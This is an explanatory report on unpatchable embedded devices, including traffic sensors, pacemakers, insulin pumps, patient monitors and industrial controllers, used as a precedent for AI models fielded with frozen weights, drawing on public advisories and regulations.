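# Unpatchable embedded devices as a precedent for AI models fielded without updates

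## What makes a device unpatchable, and what is a frozen AI model?

An embedded device is a computer built into other equipment to do a particular job, such as metering the drug in an infusion pump, opening a valve in a factory or running a home router. Like nearly all software, its software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take over the device or make it fail. On a laptop, such a flaw is normally removed with a patch, which is a change to the software. Many embedded devices never receive one. An unpatchable device is a device in use with a known flaw that nobody can in practice remove by changing its software. Hospitals, utilities and households have long used such devices, and lawmakers, most of all in the European Union, have begun to require manufacturers to support what they sell. Manufacturers are now building AI models into the same kinds of equipment, and some of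 those models cannot be corrected either. How useful unpatchable devices are as a precedent for these models depends first on what prevents a fix.

### The traffic sensors

Sensys Networks, a US company, sells cities small sensors that sit in the road surface, detect passing vehicles and report by radio to a nearby access point. The data help to time traffic lights. Cesar Cerrudo, chief technology officer of the security firm IOActive Labs, bought and examined some of the sensors. In April 2014 he reported in IOActive's *Hacking US (and UK, Australia, France, etc.) Traffic Control Systems* that a nearby attacker could take control of them and feed false data to the traffic system. From vendors' documents, he counted more than 50,000 of the devices worldwide, most in the United States.

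Cerrudo had reported the flaws the previous summer to ICS-CERT, the US government team that handled flaws in industrial equipment. The vendor said, in a reply relayed to him, that it had designed the devices to work that way and that its customers wanted them like that. The vendor had already fixed one flaw, but only in a newer version of the hardware, so a city that wanted the fix would have to replace the sensors in its roads. Computerworld reported that the hardware could not be updated.

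That turned out to be wrong, or at least out of date within months. In September 2014 Sensys released software that fixed two flaws. SecurityWeek's *Vendor Fixes Vulnerabilities in Wireless Traffic Sensors* reported the company's statement that the updates were free, went out wirelessly to sensors already installed and required no new hardware. According to the official advisory, ICS-CERT's *Sensys Networks Traffic Sensor Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2014), one of the two flaws was that the sensors accepted new software without properly checking it. The sensors therefore already had an update channel, meaning a route, remote or manual, through which a device accepts new software or a new model. It is unclear whether the flaw that supposedly required new hardware was one of the two that the software fixed.

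People also disagreed about how much harm the flaws could do. Cerrudo wrote of traffic jams and blocked ambulances. ICS-CERT expected limited influence on the timing of lights, thought an attack would require great skill, and noted that disabling a sensor might only make an intersection revert to fixed intervals. Sensys denied that Cerrudo had hacked any working system, and he agreed that he had broken into devices only in a lab and had tested passively in the streets. ICS-CERT's estimate seems more reliable, because the sensors only supply data to other firms' controllers, which have their own safeguards.

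Devices can remain vulnerable after a fix is released. About a year after the disclosure, Cerrudo tested sensors in San Francisco again and found them still unencrypted, according to a New York Times report summarised in StateScoop's *How smart cities could be vulnerable to hackers*. Washington, DC, which had fitted sensors at 25 of its 1,650 intersections, began studying their encryption only in the summer of 2015, according to Daily Herald's *Urban traffic systems could be targets for hackers*. In *An Emerging US (and World) Threat*, Cerrudo (2015) complained that the vendor had taken a year to produce a patch, and that he did not know whether it worked or whether anyone had applied it. By then he put the number of vulnerable sensors at 200,000. Such exposure can be roughly measured in flaw-years, where one flaw-year is one known flaw left open in one device for one year. Even on his lower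 count of devices, each flaw had accumulated some 50,000 flaw-years before any city had a patch to install.

### Firmware, memory and signatures

Such a sensor runs on firmware, the software stored in a device that makes its hardware work. Definitions vary slightly. *Firmware*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, covers data as well as programs, provided that the hardware stores them so that the running device cannot alter them.

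Whether firmware can be changed later depends partly on the memory that holds it. Read-only memory (ROM) is written in the factory, and one-time programmable memory can be written only once. Firmware in either is permanent, as TechTarget explains, whereas a device can erase and rewrite flash memory many times. Many chips use both ROM and flash. When the power comes on, a short program in ROM runs first and loads the main firmware from flash.

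If a device with rewritable memory accepts new firmware from anyone, an attacker can install their own, as the traffic sensors illustrate. Manufacturers usually guard against this by signing updates. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a signature, a number that depends on every part of the update file, and the device checks it with a matching public key. If someone has altered the file, or made it without the secret key, the check fails and the device refuses the update.

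The code that performs this check must itself be trustworthy, so designers often put it, or the code that starts the chain of checks, in memory that nobody can change. Engineers call this fixed starting point a root of trust. It protects the device well until somebody finds a mistake in it. *TID-220*, an entry in EMB3D, a catalogue of threats to embedded devices published by the American non-profit MITRE, gives the Nintendo Switch games console as an example. Researchers found a flaw in the ROM start-up code of the console's main chip that let people bypass the check and run their own firmware. Nintendo could ship corrected chips only in newly made consoles, so every console sold before then kept the flaw.

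### Five conditions for a fix

For a flaw to disappear from a device that is already in use, all of the following must hold.

1. **Someone finds the flaw.** This is harder than it sounds for specialised equipment. Cerrudo found that makers of city technology often sell only to governments or selected firms, so independent researchers cannot get hold of a unit to test.
2. **Someone able to write the fix still exists.** Skill alone is not enough. The writer usually needs the original source code and, where the device checks signatures, the secret key.
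3. **The fix can reach the device.** It may travel over a network or in the hands of a technician with a cable, but some route has to exist.
4. **The device can accept it.** The flawed code must sit in memory that can change, with enough room for the replacement.
5. **The owner is able and allowed to install it.** The owner needs to know about the fix, and needs the staff, the time out of service and sometimes somebody's permission.

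The Sensys sensors met the first condition in 2013, when Cerrudo examined them, and the second a year later, when the company produced its updates. If the company's account is right, units already in the road also met the third and fourth. Cerrudo could not establish whether the sensors met the fifth.

### Four kinds of unpatchable device

"Unpatchable" refers to known flaws, so a device whose flaw nobody has found is untested rather than unpatchable. Each of the other conditions produces a different kind of unpatchable device when it fails, and MITRE's public catalogues describe most of these kinds.

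Some devices can't be fully patched because the flawed code is in ROM, which no update can overwrite. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of software and hardware weaknesses, covers this case in *CWE-1310*, an entry submitted by an Intel employee. Designers can build in partial remedies before the chip is made. A chip can load a correction each time it starts, or it can carry fuses that a technician burns to change its behaviour, though fuses allow only a few small changes. Some of the code that verifies the correction will still be impossible to change.

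Other devices have no update channel. Their memory may well be rewritable, but the manufacturer built no way to get new firmware into it. MITRE's *CWE-1277*, "Firmware Not Updateable", gives the example of an internet-connected refrigerator that attackers use to send spam and that nobody can patch. The entry attributes the omission to oversight, cost and the rush to market. In 2014, Computerworld quoted Dan Geer, then chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, who worried most about devices that were "long lived and not reachable". He suggested either requiring remote updates or building in a way to disable devices at a predictable age.

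A device may also have a working update channel but no manufacturer still writing fixes. The company may have closed, or the support period, during which it undertakes to handle flaws in the product, may have ended. A device that stays in use afterwards often becomes a legacy device, one that its owner can no longer reasonably protect against current threats. MITRE's *TID-210*, the EMB3D entry on unpatchable vulnerabilities, groups these devices with those that cannot update at all, and MITRE's *CAPEC-682*, from a catalogue of attack methods, does much the same. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, but it does affect which remedies are possible. If the source code and signing key survived, a capable outsider could in principle take over the manufacturer's work. Without the key, the outsider's updates would fail the check that the device uses to block malicious ones.

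In the last kind of unpatchable device, a fix exists but the owner cannot install it. None of these MITRE entries describes this case, probably because they catalogue product defects, and here the obstacle is the owner's circumstances. Cerrudo writes that cities leave systems unpatched because they can seldom afford a duplicate of a production system to test patches on, and because they lack money and staff with security skills. Some cities had not even switched on the encryption their equipment already offered.

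A single product can contain parts of different kinds. MITRE's *CWE-1329*, the parent entry of CWE-1277 and CWE-1310, allows for this by describing a product with a component that nobody can update. The component may be a chip or third-party software that its developers no longer maintain. For all four kinds, the owner has poor options. They can replace the device, which may cost too much, or use a compensating control. This is a protection placed around the device that leaves the flaw in place, such as cutting the device off from the internet.

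### Models, weights and inference

An AI model of the kind used in devices is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera picture, into an output, such as the label "pedestrian". Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts over a great many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Running the trained model on new inputs is called inference. Inference normally doesn't change the weights, so a camera that mistakes a shadow for a burglar will make the same mistake with the same picture unless someone supplies new weights.

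How an AI model can be corrected depends on where it runs. Edge AI models run on the device that collects their data instead of in a data centre. If a doorbell sends its pictures to the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer can replace the model there overnight without changing any doorbells. But if the model runs on the doorbell's own chip, the manufacturer has to get new weights into each doorbell, and the last four conditions apply to those weights much as they apply to firmware.

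A frozen model is a fielded model whose weights do not change, either because its operator chooses not to update them or because they cannot be updated. The two cases are easy to confuse because the models behave identically in normal use.

A manufacturer may choose to freeze a model it has tested so that the test results stay valid. This is sensible because changing the weights in effect makes a new model, which may do better on the pictures that caused complaints and worse on others, so the old error rate is little help in predicting how it will perform. But the manufacturer still has the training data and a working update channel, so it can train, test and send out a replacement if the frozen model proves dangerous.

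A model may be impossible to change for any of the reasons that firmware can't be fixed. The weights may sit in ROM, the product may have no update channel, its maker may be gone, or the owner may lack permission to load new weights that already exist. One common cause of failure in a frozen model is drift, a change in the inputs or surroundings that makes the model less accurate than when it was tested. For example, a road camera trained on summer pictures may become less accurate when it snows. Another is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. A manufacturer that chose to freeze its model can weigh the benefit of a retrained one against the cost of testing it, but when nobody can change the model, the owner can only restrict what the device does or take it out of service.

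A company may choose to freeze a model's weights while keeping the ability to update them. That freeze can also become permanent without any change to the device, if the company goes bankrupt or shuts down the servers that delivered its updates.

### Updatable firmware, fixed model, and the reverse

Firmware and model weights often share a flash chip and arrive in the same update, but they can be stored and updated separately. For example, a security camera's manufacturer might have bought the person-detecting model from a supplier that has since closed. The manufacturer still sends firmware updates that fix security holes in the camera's network software, but it has neither the training data nor the expertise to correct the model, which keeps overlooking people in wheelchairs. An owner who checked the update log would think the camera was well maintained.

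A device can also have a model that can be updated and start-up code that cannot. An industrial sensor might receive new weights every month while its start-up code, stored in ROM, has a known flaw. An intruder who exploited that flaw might get past the checks that distinguish genuine weights from substitutes, so regular model updates would not show that the device was secure.

Whether CWE-1277 covers a frozen model depends on the definition of firmware. NIST's definition includes data, so weights stored in ROM would count as firmware, and a model stuck there would fall under the entry. Under a narrower definition that covers only programs, it would not, and MITRE itself warns that "firmware" has no single shared definition. The parent entry, CWE-1329, avoids this problem because it covers components that cannot be updated. MITRE does not mention AI there, but a model that nobody can replace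 clearly qualifies. A buyer who asks whether a device receives updates therefore needs separate answers for the firmware and the model.

Firmware updates are still useful when a device's AI model cannot be changed. New firmware can require higher confidence from the model before the device acts, ask a person to confirm the action, or turn the function off. These are compensating controls, which leave the model's weights unchanged and so do not correct its errors.

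## What happened when medical devices could not be fixed?

A hospital may keep a patient monitor or a scanner for 10 years, and sometimes for as long as 30. The equipment is expensive, and there is no clinical reason to replace a monitor that still measures a heartbeat correctly. The software becomes outdated sooner than the hardware, partly because the manufacturer seldom writes all of it. Many devices run on another company's operating system, and that company stops supporting each version after some years.

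Suppose the developer of an operating system supports it for ten years. A manufacturer starts building a scanner on it immediately, spends three years on design, testing and regulatory review, and then sells the scanner for five. A hospital that buys one of the last units gets only two years of support for the operating system. If it keeps the scanner for 15 years, the operating system will receive no fixes for the last 13. The hospital can't install a newer version until the manufacturer has checked that the scanner still works properly with it.

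In October 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned of 11 flaws that might let an outsider take over a medical device remotely, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026), which reviews FDA warnings. The agency drew attention to IPnet, networking software inside many medical devices. Some devices still relied on IPnet although its original vendor had stopped supporting it.

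### Legacy devices and the stages before them

This report earlier defined a legacy device as one that its owner can no longer reasonably protect. That definition follows N70, a document from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their rules. The forum released N70 in May 2022 and finalised it in 2023. Age alone doesn't make something a legacy device. A three-year-old pump may be one if it has a serious flaw that nobody can fix or shield, while a 12-year-old pump may not be if its manufacturer still sends patches.

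N70 divides a device's life into four stages. During development, the manufacturer designs the device and chooses its components, ideally considering how long their developers will support them. In the support stage, it sells the device and patches it in full. Limited support begins when the manufacturer declares the product's end of life and stops selling it. The manufacturer may still fix flaws, but may be unable to fix some components, such as an operating system that another firm has abandoned. At end of support, the manufacturer stops servicing the device, and a hospital that keeps using it takes on the risk.

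The scheme works only if hospitals know which stage each device has reached. *Principles and Practices for the Cybersecurity of Legacy Medical Devices* (Englert, 2024) describes what hospitals and manufacturers should tell each other at each stage. Phil Englert runs medical device security at Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health companies share information about threats.

### Insulin pumps that Medtronic could not update

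An insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin throughout the day. Medtronic's older MiniMed pumps also communicated by radio with a glucose meter and a monitoring system. The FDA warned in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) that these pumps posed a security risk, and recommended that patients switch to better-protected models. Someone nearby could connect to a pump by radio and change its settings. Too much insulin would cause low blood sugar, and stopping the supply could lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

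The FDA stated that Medtronic could not update the MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps to remove the risk. Medtronic recalled 11 models and offered replacements to the patients using them in the United States, an estimated 4,000 people according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2019). Patients waiting for a new pump had to operate the compensating controls themselves. According to Menon, the FDA told them to keep the old pump and anything connected to it within their control, not to share its serial number, to pay attention to its alarms and to check their glucose regularly.

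A recall of this sort depends on people sending devices back. Medtronic wrote to its customers by post and email on the day of the FDA's warning. According to the FDA recall record, Medtronic decided to notify them again in a letter dated January 4, 2023, which explained how to find a pump's software version. Three and a half years after the recall, the company evidently thought some people might still be wearing the pumps.

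### A pacemaker update with a small risk

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that would otherwise beat too slowly. St. Jude Medical, which became part of Abbott, made pacemakers that exchanged data by radio with a transmitter in the patient's home. In 2016, the research company MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters Capital published a report on flaws in these pacemakers before St. Jude had a fix. As a short seller, Muddy Waters stood to profit if St. Jude's share price fell.

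Cardiovascular Business, drawing on a review by Bryce Alexander and colleagues at Queen's University, reported that one flaw could in some cases let an attacker stop a pacemaker from responding to the home transmitter. Another might let an attacker alter commands, so that the patient received the wrong pacing or shocks.

The company dealt with the transmitters first, releasing a patch to them remotely in January 2017. Leslie Saxon reports in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices* that it reached about 300,000 transmitters within two months, more than 80% of those belonging to actively monitored patients, without any adverse event. Saxon is a professor of medicine who chairs Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity, so she was well placed to know the facts but not independent.

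The pacemakers themselves were harder to fix. In August 2017 the FDA approved new firmware that made a pacemaker accept communication only from authorised equipment. Installing it took about three minutes but required a visit to a clinic. AHA (2017) counted 465,000 affected devices in US patients. The FDA notice, which BioSpace reprinted, gave the malfunction rates that St. Jude had seen in earlier firmware updates. The right-hand column below multiplies each rate by 465,000.

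| Malfunction during the update | Stated rate | Expected number if every US device received it |
|---|---|---|
| Update fails and the previous firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 749 |
| Loss of the doctor's programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

The 14 complete failures make the decision hard. Even if the update prevented every attack that would disable a pacemaker, updating would leave fewer pacemakers disabled overall only if attackers could otherwise be expected to disable more than 14 of the 465,000 during the devices' remaining lives. That is a chance of more than 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000, for each device.

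Nobody could say whether *p* was that high. There were no known attacks on patients, but that record gives little idea of the future risk because attackers choose when to act. Publishing a flaw may attract them, and one person with working equipment could harm several patients. If attacks instead happened at random, as component failures roughly do, a record of none in 465,000 devices would suggest a rate below about 1 in 155,000 for the period so far, which would count against updating.

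A pacemaker failure during the update would also probably be less dangerous than one caused by an attack, because the patient would have help in the room. Fornell (2017) reported advice that doctors consider doing the update where temporary pacing and a replacement device were available if the patient's heart depended on the pacemaker. If doctors could rescue nine of every ten patients whose pacemakers failed in the clinic, the expected number of unrescued patients would fall from 14 to between one and two, and a much smaller risk of attack would justify the update. The FDA and Abbott left the choice to doctors and patients, and recommended against removing pacemakers as a precaution.

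Most patients in the studies did not accept the update. Cardiovascular Business reports a study of 10,854 patients with affected pacemakers in which only a quarter accepted it. Saxon similarly reports that about 25% of patients who had visited a clinic since the warning accepted the update. In a Canadian study, six of 155 patients (3.9%) did. Younger patients, men and people with newer implants were more likely to accept, perhaps because they expected to live with the device longer.

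The update seems to have gone well for those who had it. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study, apparently the large one, that found no pacing failures, but it covered too few updates to show that complete failures were as rare as stated. At the stated rate, about 2,700 updates (a quarter of 10,854) would produce an expected 0.08 complete failures, so seeing none was likely even if the true rate was several times higher. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, no failures in 2,700 updates rules out only rates above roughly 0.11%, which would have meant some 500 failures nationwide. Saxon also reported that the update had left no device permanently inoperable.

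The refusals were reasonable, given how little anyone could tell patients about the risk of attack, but they left many devices exposed. If a quarter of all US patients took the update, about 349,000 pacemakers kept the flaw, adding 349,000 flaw-years every year. The recalled insulin pumps could add at most about 4,000 a year in the United States. Most of that gap comes from the much larger number of pacemakers, but it means that a device that can be updated can leave more flaws open than one that nobody can patch. The transmitter patch reached over 80% of monitored patients in two months, largely because they didn't have to do anything. A manufacturer offering retrained weights for an AI model that owners already trust would have similar difficulty getting them installed if each owner had to accept a small risk that the update would make the device worse.

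In 2018, the company released a firmware update for its implantable defibrillators, which deliver shocks to correct dangerous heart rhythms, but some of these devices could not take new firmware at all. According to Menon, the option for those was to switch off their radio communication.

### A monitor whose patch removed its network connection

Switching off communication was also the answer for the Contec CMS8000, a vital-signs monitor from a Chinese manufacturer. On January 30, 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of flaws in the monitor that an anonymous researcher had reported to CISA. CISA now does the work that ICS-CERT did for the traffic sensors.

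The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) described three problems. First, an outsider could control the monitor remotely or make it malfunction. Second, the software contained a backdoor, which the FDA defined as functionality hidden from users that can let outsiders bypass security. That definition does not require that anyone put the backdoor there to spy. Third, once connected to the internet, the monitor collected patient data and sent them outside the hospital. AHA (2025) reported that the backdoor connected automatically to an internet address linked to a university that had no part in the patient's care.

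In *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, CISA rated the most serious flaw 9.3 out of 10 and warned that an attacker might exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once. CISA traced part of the hidden functionality to the monitor's update routine, so the update channel was part of the problem, as it had been in the traffic sensors.

No patch was available in January, so the FDA told users to unplug the network cable, switch off any wireless connection and use the monitor only where someone could see its screen. It told patients who relied on remote monitoring to stop using the device and ask about an alternative. It gave the same advice to home users who could not switch off the wireless connection, a feature that some units had without FDA authorisation. Neither agency knew of any attack on the monitors, and the FDA knew of no injuries.

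The warning also had to reach people who did not know they owned a Contec monitor. Epsimed sold the same device under the name MN-120, and CISA cautioned that resellers might use other labels. A hospital that searched its equipment list only for "Contec" could have missed some of these monitors.

On July 2, 2025, the FDA announced a patch that removes the monitor's networking completely. Hospital staff have to ask Contec for the software and instructions, and the FDA warned patients and clinicians not to install it themselves because that takes specialised expertise. For a hospital that had already disconnected its monitors from the network, the patch mainly prevents someone from reconnecting them. The monitor was therefore patchable in the strict sense, since a software change could deal with the flaws. But a nurse at a central station can no longer watch the patient through it, so a hospital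 that bought the monitor for that purpose still needs a new one.

Medtronic had used a similar remedy in 2018, when it dealt with a flaw by removing a convenience and keeping the medical function intact. The instruments doctors use to program its heart implants did not properly verify the connection over which they downloaded new software. Menon recounts that the FDA approved an update that blocked the instruments from Medtronic's download network, leaving the other existing method, in which a company representative brings the software on a USB stick.

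### Evidence of harm, and figures on hospital equipment

Menon counted 18 FDA safety communications about cybersecurity between June 2013 and January 2025, and classed the flaws in 17 of them as high-severity. None of the communications was accompanied by a report of injury or death. Menon also reports a notable increase in warnings over time, but the paper's list supports that only up to 2022. The FDA issued three warnings in each of 2021 and 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in January 2025.

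Alexander and colleagues concluded that hacking an implant requires narrow circumstances that are hard to reproduce, and the absence of reported injuries is some evidence that attacks on individual patients are rare. It is weaker evidence that none has happened. The FDA warned in 2020 that an attack on GE Healthcare monitoring equipment might go undetected because it could look like normal network traffic. A wrong insulin dose could likewise pass for an ordinary complication of diabetes.

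Hospitals have suffered more clearly from ransomware, in which criminals lock up computer systems and demand payment. In an interview with HealthTech (2026), Englert said that such attacks had interfered with hospital operations and reduced access to critical systems, affecting patient safety. The damage he described came from losing the use of devices and their data, and did not require anyone to tamper with a particular patient's pump.

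There are few good recent figures on how many hospital devices have lost their manufacturer's support. Today's Medical Developments' *Why many existing medical devices fall short* cites a cybersecurity firm's finding that 53% of connected medical devices and other internet-connected equipment in hospitals had known critical flaws. Security firms benefit from alarming numbers because they sell protection against such flaws. The figure suggests that serious flaws are common in hospitals, but it doesn't show how many devices are unpatchable. It includes devices for which a patch exists but the hospital has not installed it, and leaves out unsupported devices with no known critical flaw.

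### Section 524B and the devices already installed

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical devices. The section took effect on March 29, 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. It applies to "cyber devices", medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

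A manufacturer seeking FDA permission to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and dealing with flaws that emerge after sale. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and must make patches available, on a regular schedule for ordinary known flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also list the device's software components, so that a hospital worried about IPnet could look up which of its devices contained it. The section does not set a minimum number of years of support, so it narrows but does not close the gap between how long the hardware lasts and how long its software is supported. Its update duty concerns security, so a diagnostic AI model that became less accurate through drift would not trigger it, though the FDA has a separate scheme for agreeing changes to AI models with manufacturers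 in advance.

The FDA explains what it expects in guidance for manufacturers, and on June 27, 2025, it issued a final version with a new section on cyber devices. The guidance reads "can connect to the internet" broadly, so that even a USB port may bring a device within the law. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device "select updates" guidance*, by a law firm that advises on such applications, calls the definition expansive. The firm adds that the guidance may affect findings of "substantial equivalence", the judgement that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. A manufacturer may thus find that matching an older product's medical performance is not enough if the new one has weaker security. (In the EU, medical devices have their own legislation and fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.)

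All this does little for the pumps and monitors that hospitals already own. Section 524B applies when a manufacturer submits a device for review, so a model that the FDA authorised before March 2023 can stay in use, and even on sale, without meeting it, unless the manufacturer changes it enough to need a new review. If hospitals keep devices for 15 years and replace an equal share each year, by October 2026 they will have replaced about 23% of their stock since the law took effect, and they will not finish until 2038. Some of the replacements will also be models authorised before March 2023.

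The FDA relies mostly on recommendations for devices already on the market. Its *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) advises manufacturers on handling flaws in these devices, but it is not binding. Manufacturers can't reasonably blame the FDA for most delays in security updates. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* notes that the FDA treats these updates as routine and often does not review them again, yet most manufacturers are slow to provide them.

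That leaves hospitals with replacing the devices or protecting them by other means. For the GE equipment, the FDA advised hospitals to separate the patient monitor network from the rest of the hospital network and to use firewalls. CISA gave similar advice on the Contec monitors, and told hospitals that could not disconnect them to block the outside addresses the monitors sent data to. These measures need staff who know what is on the network and can follow a technical warning. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, groups representing health care providers and patients said they had trouble understanding federal notices about flaws and did not always know whom to ask for help.

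Englert advises finding out where the risks lie and making cybersecurity part of replacement planning. In N70's terms, a hospital would ask for a device's end-of-support date before buying it and use that date to budget for a successor. This would not protect a device whose flaw is discovered next week, but the hospital would learn that a monitor needs replacing before a federal agency tells it to unplug the cable.

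## How do factories and utilities live with controllers that cannot be fixed?

A hospital can unplug a faulty monitor and send a nurse to look at the patient, but a water company can seldom do the same with the computers that run its pumps. Many of these are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), sturdy computers wired to sensors and to equipment such as valves and motors. In a short cycle that repeats all day, a PLC reads the sensors, runs a program that engineers have written for that plant, and sets the valves and motors accordingly. At a water tower, the program may do little more than start a pump when the level drops and stop it when the tank is full.

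That job hardly changes over the years, so a plant has little reason to replace a controller that still does it. Protocols, the rules controllers follow to exchange messages, last just as long. According to *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025), many plants still rely on Modbus, which dates from 1979, and DNP3, from 1993.

### Why operators leave patches uninstalled

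Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, attributes the slow patching of OT to the need to keep it running, the time vendors take to recheck their systems after a change, and a lack of suitable patch-management tools.

Waiting for scheduled maintenance alone causes long delays. If a chemical plant can update its controllers only during a yearly maintenance stop, and patches appear evenly through the year, they will wait six months on average, even if the staff never miss an opportunity. The wait is longer if the supplier of the whole control system hasn't yet confirmed that the patch works with it, or if a change to safety equipment requires a new approval.

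Operators also fear that a patch will break a working process, and some patches are flawed enough to justify caution. *Concluding OT:ICEFALL* (Wetzels and Hassanien, 2023) reported that incomplete patches for industrial products had led to the discovery of new flaws. Operators often decide to wait because patching is certain to stop production, while an attack may never come.

*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025), which scanned the internet for devices using 15 industrial protocols, found that operators were widely reluctant to patch and left known flaws open for years. The finding probably overstates the problem across industry, because owners who leave controllers reachable from the internet are likely less careful than most.

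### A missing root of trust in Siemens controllers

Some controllers would remain flawed even if their owners installed every update. In January 2023 Siemens disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2022-38773, in its S7-1500 series. Red Balloon Security, which found the flaw, describes more than 100 affected models in *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series*.

The S7-1500 lacked a proper root of trust, whereas the Nintendo Switch had one with a mistake in it. The S7-1500's firmware is encrypted, and a separate security chip helps decrypt it, but the controller has no unalterable component to check the first code that runs, and new firmware can't add that hardware. Someone with physical access to the controller could therefore install altered firmware that survived restarts and might defeat later official updates without the owner noticing.

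Siemens plans no fix for the affected models and advises owners to keep them in locked cabinets. By January 2025 it listed 38 new hardware versions with a secure start-up mechanism and was working on more, but owners have to buy one to benefit.

Siemens rated the flaw only 4.6 out of 10 because an attacker needs physical access. Red Balloon was more worried. It found that an attacker with access to a single controller could produce altered firmware that most of the series would accept, then use another flaw to deliver it over a network. Anyone can buy a controller, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's. The low score seems fair for the flaw on its own, but a locked cabinet protects only against physical tampering. Protection against the network attack depends on limiting who can reach the controller over the network, which Siemens also tells owners to do.

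### Rockwell's shared key

Engineers program Logix controllers, made by the US company Rockwell Automation, with software on a PC. The software uses a secret key to show the controller that it is a genuine Rockwell product. Researchers at Soonchunhyang University in South Korea and at the security firms Kaspersky and Claroty independently found that an outsider could recover the key from the software. According to Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021), anyone who had the key and could reach a controller over the network might change its settings or program. The flaw scored the maximum of 10 for severity, and the advisory covers 18 lines of controllers.

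Rockwell determined that no patch could address the flaw, presumably because controllers and programming software worldwide use the same key, and a factory that changed it in only one of the two would lock its engineers out of their own machines.

Rockwell recommends compensating controls instead. The simplest is a physical switch on the controller that blocks changes to the program when set to "Run". Another is CIP Security, an addition to the network protocol that authenticates each connection without relying on the shared key. Some controllers support it directly, while others need an extra module or a separate device in front of them. For several older lines, Rockwell specifically recommends only the switch, and for one, SoftLogix 5800, it offers only general advice on network design.

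Even these protections can depend on updates, so an operator that never updates its controllers may miss them too. Owners of one ControlLogix model with firmware version 31, for example, have to install version 32 or later to use CIP Security directly, or else buy the module.

In March 2026, five years after the first advisory, CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks* reported that federal agencies had until March 26 to deal with it. By then, every controller that had been in service and unprotected since the first advisory had accumulated five flaw-years. Rockwell's advisory now marks the flaw as exploited but describes no attack, and the CISA entry reproduced by GCVE (2026), a public database of flaws, lists its use in ransomware as unknown. These records therefore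 don't show whether the victims had set the switch or installed CIP Security, or whether either protection failed.

### Protocols that never ask who is speaking

Many industrial protocols have no authentication, so the controller doesn't check who sent a command. If someone on the network sends a valid Modbus message to switch off a cooling pump, the controller switches it off. The protocols' designers cared about safety and reliability and did not expect strangers on the network. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* recounts how a former employee with a laptop and a radio transmitter took over a sewage system and released a million litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers.

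In June 2022 the security firm Forescout published *OT:ICEFALL*, a study of such weaknesses. It began with 56 flaws in products from ten manufacturers, and CISA (2022) issued advisories for many of them. The study's final count was 61 flaws, affecting more than 100 models from 13 manufacturers. About 38% of the flaws exposed passwords or other credentials, 21% let an attacker alter firmware, and 14% let an attacker run their own code. Nine of the original 56 involved protocols with no authentication.

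*Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) describes the research behind the study. The team took 45 product families common among Forescout's customers, worked out how each one communicated, and found at least one trivial flaw in every family. The table below shows how many flaws the paper lists for each manufacturer and effect.

| Manufacturer | Exposed credentials | Altered settings, files or firmware | Bypassed login | Attacker's code runs | Total |
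|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | 10 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| Honeywell | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Motorola | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Omron | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Yokogawa | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bently Nevada | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| JTEKT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Phoenix Contact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Schneider Electric | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Siemens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **16** | **5** | **10** | **51** |

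The paper's text gives a total of 53, slightly more than the paper lists. The table isn't a fair ranking of manufacturers, because the team looked at many more Emerson products than Siemens ones.

Forescout sells network monitoring, so it gains from findings that make monitoring look necessary. But a second researcher checked each finding, and the team sent all of them to the manufacturers. The manufacturers' objections were partly about what counts as a flaw. Yokogawa did not accept that unsigned firmware was a vulnerability. Emerson also did not consider several of the findings vulnerabilities and issued no advisories for them, so an owner who relied on official notices would not have heard of them. Security certificates were not much help either, since 74% of the product families had one.

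Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with ordinary patches, and authenticated versions of several protocols exist. However, once a controller requires authentication, it rejects older devices that can't provide it, so a plant has to upgrade both ends of each connection. *Cyber security of OT networks* found that plants had installed the newer versions unevenly. Some manufacturers also leave the safer option off by default. Schneider Electric, for example, added an encrypted protocol to some of its power meters, but owners have to enable it. Forescout expects full repair to take a very long time.

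### Zones, conduits and other protections

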